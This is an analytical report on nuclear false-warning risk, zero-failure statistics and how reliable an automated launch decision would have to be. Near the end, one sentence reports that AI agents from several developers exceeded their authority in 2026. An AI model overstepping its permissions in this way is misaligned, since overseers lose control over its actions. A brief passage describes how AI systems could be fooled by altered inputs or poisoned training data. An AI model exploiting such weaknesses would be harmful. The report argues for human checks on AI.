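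Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and treat this as evidence of algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The design would have given the cadets about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

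Training may not explain all of the encouraging difference between cadets and the public. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widely used, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets also did much better in practice, getting 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent. A difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the model cannot adjust for the three-year gap. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They still need to repeat the test with experienced officers.

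Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is sensible, but any machine used to advise on a nuclear launch would come with the strongest possible assurances. Petrov's system reported its highest level of confidence, and he doubted it partly because it was new.

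The experiments may also understate the problem because the advice they gave people was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. American officers in 1979 and 1980 dealt with harmless signals every day, so they had practice in questioning what they saw. If a better system raised a false alarm only once in ten years, most of the operators who had to recognise it would never have seen one before.

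## How much risk does the record rule out?

Officers have dismissed every serious false warning so far, and no known accident has produced a nuclear yield. Statisticians can calculate how much risk a run without failures rules out, though such a run does not prove that the safeguards work. Doctors often use the same method when a new operation has not yet caused any deaths.

Suppose every trial has the same probability p of failure, and no trial affects another. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability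 of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n to surgeons who have more than 30 cases. With fewer cases, 3/n is too high and the exact formula is better.

The table applies the exact formula to the nuclear record. The 77 years run from the first Soviet test in 1949.

| What counts as a trial | Trials without a failure | Highest failure probability not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
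|---|---|---|
| A year with two or more nuclear states, where failure means nuclear war | 77 | 3.8% a year |
| An accident on the official American list, where failure means a nuclear explosion | 32 | 8.9% per accident |
| The same, without the 16 that Schlosser said could not have caused one | 16 | 17% per accident |
| A serious false warning, where failure means a launch | 10 | 26% per warning |
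| The same, on a stricter count | 5 | 45% per warning |

These are upper limits, and the true risks could be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit as a best guess, to be conservative, can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these limits compounds the pessimism.

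Even so, the limits are loose. At 3.8 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within a decade would be about one in three, and 77 years of peace do not quite exclude that rate. The accident record cannot establish a probability anywhere near as low as the one in a million that the Walske criteria allow. Most of the listed accidents also involved weapons without modern safety devices, so they are poor evidence that today's warheads are either safe or dangerous.

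### What this means for human checks

The false warnings test the steps between a serious alarm and a launch, which are mostly people checking other data and deciding to wait. If one such warning in four led to a launch, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that ten of them would pass without one. The record therefore does not show that human checks are highly reliable, or that they are unreliable. It would take about 300 serious false warnings without a launch to show that people stop at least 99 per cent of them.

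In 18 months, American officers held 147 conferences about possible threats and 3,703 routine ones. Counting the threat conferences as trials would lower the upper limit on the risk to 2 per cent, and counting the routine ones would lower it to below 0.1 per cent. But most of those signals gave officers little reason to believe in an attack, so dismissing them correctly is weak evidence of what the same officers would do if their screens showed many incoming missiles.

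At the other extreme, the count could include only decisions by a national leader. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) identifies one case in which a false warning led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. With a single trial, the formula excludes only failure probabilities above 95 per cent.

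### Two doubtful assumptions

The calculation requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Neither condition fits nuclear history well.

The risk has not been constant. Hellman estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10 per cent of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, in only 0.13 per cent of the time. The upper limit still holds for the average risk over the period, but it is a bad forecast, because an average that includes October 1962 may be too high for a quiet year and much too low for the next crisis.

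Lack of independence is a bigger problem for the false warnings. The five American warnings of 1979 and 1980 all came from one system, and the last two had the same cause. Officers who had seen the November 1979 alarm also had good reason to distrust their screens the following June. If the five warnings count as only three independent trials, the limit rises from 45 to 63 per cent.

### Estimating each step

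An upper limit on the risk doesn't help much in choosing between policies, so some analysts have tried to estimate the risk itself. They use probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that divides the path to a disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each step from whatever evidence exists.

Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, illustrates this with the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst on runway debris and broke open a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst who looked only at crashes would have missed these earlier failures.

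In 2008 Hellman applied the method to one route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba like that of 1962. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, sets out most of the inputs. He found three events in 50 years that might have started such a crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6 per cent a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis, so he put the chance of the next step at one in three. He then assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this would grow into full-scale war:

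0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

Hellman estimated the risk at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year and called this a lower bound because it covers only one route to war.

Hellman's estimate is a lower bound only if its inputs are right, and the last two are not based on historical frequencies. For the chance of nuclear use, Hellman relied on what participants thought in 1962. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1 per cent. Hellman discounted Bundy's view because Kennedy's advisers did not know about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines and had largely overlooked the possibility of battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, but using his figure would cut the bottom of Hellman's range tenfold, to 0.002 per cent.

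The first two inputs are also less certain than they appear. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that if history had gone slightly differently, there might have been between zero and six initiating events.

### War by false warning

Barrett and colleagues modelled the danger most relevant to automating launch decisions, which is that the United States or Russia launches in response to an attack that is not happening. They took false alarm rates from American figures for 1977 to 1983, when each year had 43 to 255 conferences about possible threats and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. They assumed that the Russian system behaves the same way.

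In the model, leaders consider launching during calm periods only if both satellites and radar indicate an attack. In a crisis, they also consider it if only one kind of sensor indicates an attack, or if officers have not resolved an alarm before the time for a decision runs out. The model's crises happen most often once in 50 years, and they last between 13 and 30 days. Barrett and colleagues also included the possibility that one side mistakes a terrorist's nuclear explosion for an attack by the other, but this added little to the risk. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

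Their average result was a 2 per cent chance of such a war each year. The median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed that no leader would believe a false warning in calm times, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

The range is wide mostly because evidence is missing about the later steps, above all the leader's decision. The model starts by treating every launch probability from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases that have occurred. There is one case in calm times, the Norwegian rocket, and none in a crisis. This gives an average chance of launching of one in three in calm times and one in two in a crisis. These averages reflect the lack of evidence and are almost no guide to what a president would do. Barrett and colleagues accept that the weakness of their approach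 may be most obvious here.

They also checked their results against the absence of war since 1975. Thirty-seven years without a war rule out only risks above 8 per cent a year, so almost any estimate would pass this check, as theirs does. The model is probably more useful for comparing scenarios than for estimating the total risk. For example, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders longer to decide, the model's median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

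### A model without a number

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war and found 14. In six, a state knowingly strikes first after a war or crisis escalates. In the other eight, it mistakenly believes it is under nuclear attack. Four of those begin with a real nuclear explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm. They also compiled 60 historical incidents, which they thought might be the largest such collection.

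The paper gives no probability, because an estimate would take considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong. It also rejects the shortcut of dividing one nuclear war by the 72 years since 1945, because the Second World War began before any country had nuclear weapons and ended with only one country having them.

Hellman has been more willing to give a total, and puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, October 2022), he compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that is a rise from about 1 to about 17 per cent a year.

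| Estimate | What it covers | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | American or Russian launch on a false warning | Median 0.9%, mean 2%, 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
| Baum and colleagues, 2018 | All routes to nuclear war | No figure given |
| Hellman, 2022 | Nuclear war, before the invasion of Ukraine | About 1% |
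| Hellman, 2022 | Nuclear war, during the war in Ukraine | About 17% |

The record of no nuclear war does little to settle which of these estimates is right. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been 46 per cent at a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only two to one. A risk of 17 per cent a year for even 20 years would be very hard to reconcile with the record, but Hellman's figure applies only while the war lasts. Scouras concludes in *Reflections* that no single method is adequate and that analysts should combine case studies, expert judgment and risk models.

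Confirming that the risk is very low is much harder. Hellman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, used his own reading of the 1957 limits on accidental explosions to put the acceptable risk of full-scale war at about 0.0005 per cent a year. Showing from the absence of war alone that the risk is that low would take roughly 600,000 years.

### What near-misses add

Near-misses seem to be the best way to learn more from a record that contains no nuclear wars. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, draws the most modest conclusion from them, that the risk is not zero. Hellman goes further, comparing each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. If the coin falls flat on tails every time, it is probably weighted that way, but if it sometimes teeters on its edge first, there is more reason to worry.

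The number of past near-misses has very little effect on the estimated risk of a launch. Suppose there have been n serious false warnings in 77 years, or n/77 a year. With the same starting assumption as Barrett and colleagues, the average chance that the next one leads to a launch is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.9 per cent a year for five warnings, 1.1 per cent for ten and 1.2 per cent for fifty. Historians could find dozens more false warnings in the archives and the estimate would barely change, because each would be evidence both that alarms are more common and that people are better at dismissing them. Barrett and colleagues found the same effect when they cut the number of false alarms in their model. The risk fell by less than they might have expected, because officers then had a shorter record of handling alarms safely.

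The risk therefore depends on how close each incident came. For B-59, Hellman suggests a roughly 25 per cent chance that the crew would have used the nuclear torpedo, if the reports are correct, because one of the two officers wanted to use it. This is much too simple, because two men's views on one night are no basis for estimating a frequency. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order that risked a fight with Russian troops. Hellman similarly starts from 50 per cent there, because one of the two was prepared to take the risk.

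Nobody has a clearly better way to estimate these numbers, which is why Tertrais could read the same incidents so differently from Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House. They agree on many of the facts but differ over what the next person would have done if the one who stopped had gone ahead. For most incidents, there is no evidence that could settle that question.

### Would anyone be left to count?

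Baum and colleagues argue that the record is misleading because, if a near-miss had ended in a global nuclear war, there might be few people left to study it. The continuing risk is therefore probably higher than the record suggests.

They cite a 2010 paper in which Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow. A catastrophe that killed every possible observer could not appear in anybody's past, however likely it had been. By this argument, survivors would see 77 peaceful years whether the risk was 1 or 0.1 per cent a year, the two levels compared above. Those years would therefore give them no reason to favour the lower risk, even by two to one.

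Critics reply that survival is evidence. In a standard example, all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss the prisoner. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because his survival would otherwise be so unlikely. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that unobservable catastrophes do not bias estimates of risk in the way the argument claims.

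The critics seem to be right about people who were alive in 1949. They could have worked out in advance that peace was more likely if the risk was low, and those still living can see whether peace lasted. The case is less clear for people born later, because they might never have been born if there had been a war, and philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence.

The dispute matters less for nuclear weapons than for a catastrophe certain to kill everyone. An explosion at Goldsboro would have left almost everyone alive to record it, so the shadow hardly affects the accident figures. A full-scale war would probably leave survivors too, though far fewer. If the argument is correct, it mainly weakens the upper limit of 3.8 per cent a year on nuclear war. Survivors could still measure how often false warnings occur, since they remember the harmless ones, but not what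 share of warnings end in a war that nobody survives.

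## How reliable would an automated launch decision have to be?

The public record contains about ten serious false warnings in 77 years, or one every eight years. Others probably remain secret, so one every five years, or 0.2 a year, is a reasonable round figure. Suppose a state replaced its duty officers, commanders and leader with a machine that launches whenever it classifies a warning as real. If there are f serious false warnings a year and the machine classifies each one as real with probability q, it will launch by mistake an average of fq times a year.

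Suppose a state tolerated a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken launch each year. The number of false warnings per year (f) multiplied by the chance of accepting each one (q) could then be no more than 0.000001. If f were 0.2, or one false warning every five years on average, the system could wrongly accept at most five in a million false warnings (q = 0.000005).

By the 3/n rule, the machine would have to reject about 600,000 false warnings without a mistake to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. If it wrongly accepted one, testers would need about 950,000 warnings in total. The warnings would also have to be independent and representative of those the machine would receive in service.

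| Tolerated chance of a mistaken launch each year | Highest acceptable q | False warnings to pass without error | Time for real life to supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 3 million years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 60 | 300 years |

Few people would accept a one-in-100 chance of a mistaken launch each year, yet showing that a machine met even that standard would take six times as many serious false warnings as have ever occurred. The machine must also be more reliable when false warnings are more frequent. American officers dealt with five in about eight months in 1979 and 1980. At that rate, a machine limited to one mistaken launch in a million years could mistake only one false warning in 7.5 million for a real attack.

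### Who would choose the tolerance?

Engineers can calculate q once someone has chosen the tolerance, but that choice is political. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Designers accept more risk from the system's own faults in exchange for better protection from the enemy. An armed force setting the tolerance for its own launch system would have the same reason to choose a looser one.

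The precedents are limits that American officials set for accidental explosions of American weapons. But a mistaken launch would mostly kill people in another country and then, if that country retaliated, people in the country that launched, so no single government can accept the risk for both. The risks also add up across countries. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a machine that just met a limit of one chance in 10,000 of a mistaken launch a year, the chance of a mistaken launch somewhere in the world would be almost one in 1,000 a year.

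If a mistaken launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a launch each year would mean accepting an average of 10,000 deaths a year. At a chance of one in a million, the average would be 100 deaths a year.

Instead of setting a numerical target, a government could require only that the machine do no worse than people. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. But nobody knows how often people would fail at launch decisions. Ten correct dismissals rule out only error rates above 26 per cent, so we couldn't tell whether a machine that accepted one false warning in five was worse than the officers it replaced.

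### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a real nuclear attack comes once in 1,000 years and the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks. Over 1,000 years it would report 0.99 real attacks on average, along with 200 false ones:

0.99 / (0.99 + 200) = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

About one alarm in 200 would therefore be real. If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, there would be two in 1,000 years instead of 200, but two out of three alarms would still be false.

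An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would be right 99.5 per cent of the time under the original assumptions. All the serious warnings so far have been false, so their outcomes alone cannot show whether officers would also have dismissed a real attack.

The attack rates used here, including one attack in 1,000 years, are illustrations rather than estimates. If the rate were one in 100 years, about 5 per cent of alarms would be real. If it were one in 10,000 years, about 0.05 per cent would be. The figures can change much more in a crisis. The table assumes 99 per cent detection throughout.

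| Conditions | Chance of a real attack in the period | False alarms expected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary year, false alarms a hundred times rarer | 0.1% | 0.002 | 33% |
| 30-day crisis | 1% | 0.016 | 38% |
| 30-day crisis, false alarms ten times as frequent | 1% | 0.16 | 6% |
| Severe 30-day crisis | 10% | 0.016 | 86% |
| Severe 30-day crisis, false alarms ten times as frequent | 10% | 0.16 | 38% |

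False alarms may well become more frequent in a crisis, partly because of hurried changes like those to the American radars in October 1962.

To weigh an alarm sensibly, a machine would need an estimate of how likely an attack was at the time. Whoever supplied that estimate could in effect decide whether the machine launched. Officials convinced that war was coming would enter a high number, and the machine would then need less evidence from its sensors to launch.

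### The cost of missing an attack

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the system will miss more real attacks. If attacks came once every 1,000 years on average, a system that detected 99 per cent of them would miss one about every 100,000 years.

Launching missiles does not stop the ones already on their way, so a missed warning is less serious than a failure of missile defence. A state that misses the warning loses the forces destroyed before it can use them, mainly missiles in silos and bombers on runways, but it can still retaliate with submarines at sea. A state whose forces could not survive a first strike might be unable to retaliate at all, and an enemy who knew how to avoid detection might be more tempted to attack.

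The certainty a machine should need before launching depends on how bad a launch on a false warning would be compared with a failure to launch before a real attack lands. If the false launch is 100 times as bad, the machine should launch only when it is at least 99 per cent certain that the attack is real. If the two are equally bad, 50 per cent is enough. If an alarm starts with a 0.5 per cent chance of being real, the machine would need further evidence about 200 times as likely to appear in a real attack as in a false alarm to reach 50 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, it would need evidence about 20,000 times as likely.

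### What testing can and cannot show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software by running it. They expected that testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight would take 1,141,550 years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

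This problem might seem not to apply to launch decisions, because they are rare. Butler and Finelli assume software that handles ten inputs a second, but they accept that testers could in theory measure the reliability of a system that rarely acts and runs quickly. If the system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. At that speed, testers could run 600,000 false warnings in about 17 hours.

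Finding 600,000 realistic false warnings is the harder problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that test results predict performance only if the test cases are statistically representative of actual use. Testers have about ten real examples and would have to simulate the rest from causes they had already thought of. Ten thousand simulated moonrises would be good evidence that the machine could recognise the moon, but would show almost nothing about how it would handle a faulty communications chip. Cases that share a cause are also not independent trials, so the effective number of tests could be much closer to ten than to 600,000. The fq calculation also leaves out any mistakes the machine made with ordinary sensor data, which it would be reading all the time.

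Faster computers have not removed this difficulty. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that low-cost simulation now makes very long tests feasible, but say the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and judges the answers correctly.

A long period without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if software has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To claim an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would first need to observe a billion hours without failure. They could claim more if they had strong grounds for confidence before testing, but then the claim would rest mostly on those grounds.

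Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing faults brings diminishing returns because the common ones tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to test again after each repair. Retraining a learned system could change its response to many inputs, which would make earlier test results even weaker evidence.

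Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

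The protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B needed a failure probability of one in 10 million each time it had to act, which is 50 times stricter than the required value of q. But a reactor protection system can shut the reactor down whenever there is doubt, and an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money. Engineers also have a good idea of what a dangerous reactor looks like. A launch system has no action that is safe both in a real attack and in a false alarm, and nobody has a list of all the ways a false alarm can look like an attack.

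### Why several programs share the same mistakes

Designers might try to reach a very low q by having several teams write separate programs and requiring the programs to agree before a launch. As with the barriers in a warhead, the designers could multiply the programs' error rates only if their mistakes were independent.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the idea on a very similar task. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on the same million randomly generated cases and checked its answers against those of a trusted program. They estimated that a million unusual radar events could correspond to about 20 years of operation.

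Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

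Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same result as comparing the angles, but rounding could make the results differ in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Shared faults appeared across the two universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of them.

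Littlewood and Strigini describe another reason for shared failures. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on a case, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if different teams wrote them independently. The false warnings that matter most are probably among the harder inputs, because they look most like real attacks.

Knight and Leveson acknowledge that the programs were short, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the results may not apply to other problems. A program also counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Most of these outputs were intermediate steps, so not every failure meant a wrong launch decision. The experiment still shows that designers cannot assume programs will fail independently, and they cannot easily prove it by testing. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs fail together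 once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Les Hatton showing that using several programs may still improve reliability in practice, even when their failures are related. Having AI models write the programs would make extra versions easier to produce, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that earlier research on AI-written code had not examined whether the versions fail independently. Models trained on much of the same material could easily repeat one another's mistakes.

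### Why the case for warheads does not carry over

Warhead engineers could not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion by testing either. They relied instead on simple physical properties. In Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, for example, heat disables a part essential for detonation before the safety barriers fail.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can often build a physical system to withstand more stress than it will meet, then trust it under ordinary conditions, because a slightly larger load usually has a slightly larger effect. Software rarely offers such a margin. A tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output, and failures come from particular combinations of events that may involve no unusual stress. A mathematical proof can show that a program follows its specification, but not that the specification is right. Proving that the Thule radar's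 software met its specification would not have helped in 1960 if the specification had left out the moon.

A learned system is even harder to check, because it learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. No country has carried out a nuclear missile attack, so the system's designers would have to simulate every example of one. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that people could fool such systems into confident mistakes by altering the input, or corrupt them by tampering with the training data. They judged the technology too immature to handle nuclear operations without human control.

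AI has improved greatly since then, but better performance on familiar inputs does not show that it is reliable enough to make launch decisions. Nearly every serious false warning had a cause that the system's designers had not allowed for, so the main test of an automated launch system would be how it handled unfamiliar inputs. An enemy could also search for an input that made the system launch or kept it from launching, and even 600,000 randomly chosen tests would not show how it would respond to such an input.

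Designers could make the system fail safe, as they do with warheads, so that anything unfamiliar would prevent a launch. But a real attack would also be unfamiliar, so a system that applied this rule strictly might never launch.

### How aviation and the Pentagon deal with the problem

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical standard for rare disasters, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A launch machine that ran all year and just met the standard would have about a nine in a million chance of failing each year, nine times the strictest tolerance in the first table.

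But the figure excludes software faults. For software, aviation's DO-178B guidance relied largely on developers following approved practices. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this as demanding a very low probability of failure, admitting that nobody could prove software met it, and then certifying the software on weaker grounds. Others instead concluded from their work that certifying without such proof was right because the proof was impossible. Aviation engineers can also learn from a huge number of flights, whereas an automated launch system would meet a serious false warning only every few years, and its first mistake could start a nuclear war.

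*Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of the US Department of Defense's safety manual, describes the "inadvertent launch analysis" that the services normally carry out for each weapon system or launch platform. Analysts look at how human errors, component failures and combinations of the two could cause an unintended launch. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. They cover the whole system, including the equipment that controls and launches the weapon, and update the analysis when the system changes.

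The analysis "may or may not be quantitative", so it need not produce a probability. The full manual, DoD (1996), sets numerical limits for one-point safety and requires numerical design criteria for premature detonation. But it requires only "positive measures to prevent" inadvertent launch, and defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility rather than giving absolute assurance.

These analyses also seem to leave out the mistake that matters most here, a launch ordered because of a false warning. A president who gives a valid order for that reason intends the launch, so it is not inadvertent in the manual's sense. If a machine made the decision, misreading a radar could itself be a technical malfunction that caused a launch. Analysts would have to include the whole warning system in their fault tree, along with every kind of false warning it might receive.

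American commanders have numerical measures of reliability, but these concern the failure to carry out a valid launch order, not the risk of a mistaken launch. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a 2020 instruction under which the services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out. For the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, 99 per cent connectivity counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. These figures measure only the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, because they start from a valid order and leave out the chance that somebody gives it in response to a false warning. Hayes adds that the instruction does not cover the reliability of AI.

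### How reliable current AI is

The published reliability of AI systems is far below the required levels, though most of the tests measure something quite different from missile warning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete 50 per cent and 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that the length at 80 per cent success was doubling about every four months.

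That is rapid progress in task length, but 80 per cent success still means one failure in five attempts. This is 40,000 times the error rate a launch machine would be allowed under a tolerance of one in a million a year. The comparison is rough, because a narrow program that only classified missile tracks could be much more reliable than a general model doing hours of work. No public evaluation appears to have tested such a program on realistic false warnings. Testers would also need to measure more than accuracy, because AI agents from more than one developer exceeded their authority in several incidents in 2026.

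### Would it be safer if AI only advised?

Even AI that is not reliable enough to make launch decisions could help officers recognise false alarms, while leaving the decision to people.

Existing warning systems are already partly automated. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that rule-based AI identifies missile launches and passes the results to human operators for checking. They also describe a NORAD program that combines previously separate data from more than 300 sensors. Officers dismissed past false warnings mainly by comparing one source with another, so software that did this faster could give them time they lacked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* makes a similar case for using AI to process satellite and radar data.

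The benefit of better warning software depends on how leaders respond to its alarms. If the software made false alarms a hundred times rarer, the risk of a mistaken launch would fall unless leaders became at least a hundred times as likely to act on each one. They would have good reason to take each alarm more seriously, since the chance that it was real would have risen from 0.5 to 33 per cent. Suppose leaders would launch on one false alarm in 1,000 today, and on one in 20 after the improvement. If false alarms fell from 0.2 to 0.002 a year, the risk of a mistaken launch would only halve, from 0.0002 to 0.0001 a year.

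An independent human check would also loosen the requirement on the machine. If people stopped nine out of ten false warnings that the machine had accepted, q could be ten times as high, and testers would need 60,000 trials instead of 600,000. The check would be weaker if people trusted the machine too readily (automation bias) or saw only the data it had already used. The Federation's memo therefore recommends testing AI together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

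The safest advisory role for the software would be to flag evidence that an alarm is false, but never to raise an alarm or strengthen one. Its mistakes could then delay a response to a real attack, but could not make a false warning look more convincing. Officers would still need to see the original sensor data, in case the software wrongly flagged a real attack as a false alarm.

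## Why would a state let a machine decide, and what has come near it?

A state might let a machine decide because it fears that a real attack would leave nobody able to order retaliation. This fear is one half of the always/never dilemma, and the other half, the fear of a mistaken launch, is a reason not to automate. Missile submarines can survive a surprise attack, but their crews normally wait for an order. An enemy that killed the leaders, or cut their links to the forces, might therefore escape retaliation even if many of the victim's weapons survived.

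Newer weapons could also shorten the warning time. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who says a hypersonic cruise missile may strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take indirect routes, so leaders might not learn of an attack until it was nearly over.

If a state were certain to retaliate whatever happened to its leaders, an enemy would gain much less by killing them. That certainty might also make a mistaken launch less likely. A president who expects to be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch on warning, but if he knows that his forces will retaliate without him, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. This is the best argument for delegation, but it supports only a system that waits for nuclear explosions, because a machine that fired on a warning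 would leave no time to find out that the warning was false.

### Delegating to people

Governments first dealt with this problem by delegating the authority to people. In May 1957 President Eisenhower approved a policy that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons without a specific order from him, and by the end of 1959 they had detailed instructions. The permission applied only if there was no time to get a decision from the president or whoever was legally acting for him. It covered defending the United States against attack, retaliating for a nuclear attack on it, and responding to a major attack on American forces abroad or at sea.

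The main danger was that a commander might think these conditions applied when no nuclear war had begun. Eisenhower worried that someone down the chain of command would do something foolish. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned the new president, Kennedy, that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Losing contact is weak evidence of an attack, as the Minuteman outage of 2010 showed, but on B-59 the loss of contact made it easier for Savitsky to believe that war had started.

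The instructions could also be too sweeping. In October 1968 advisers told President Johnson that if he died or disappeared during an attack, the existing plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack had been conventional or accidental. Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances. The American government does not say whether any commander has such authority today.

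In Britain, each new prime minister instead writes sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister therefore chooses the response in advance, but the captains must first judge whether the government has been destroyed, reportedly by checks that include listening for BBC radio. They can take much longer over that judgment than a leader who has to launch on warning.

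### Perimeter

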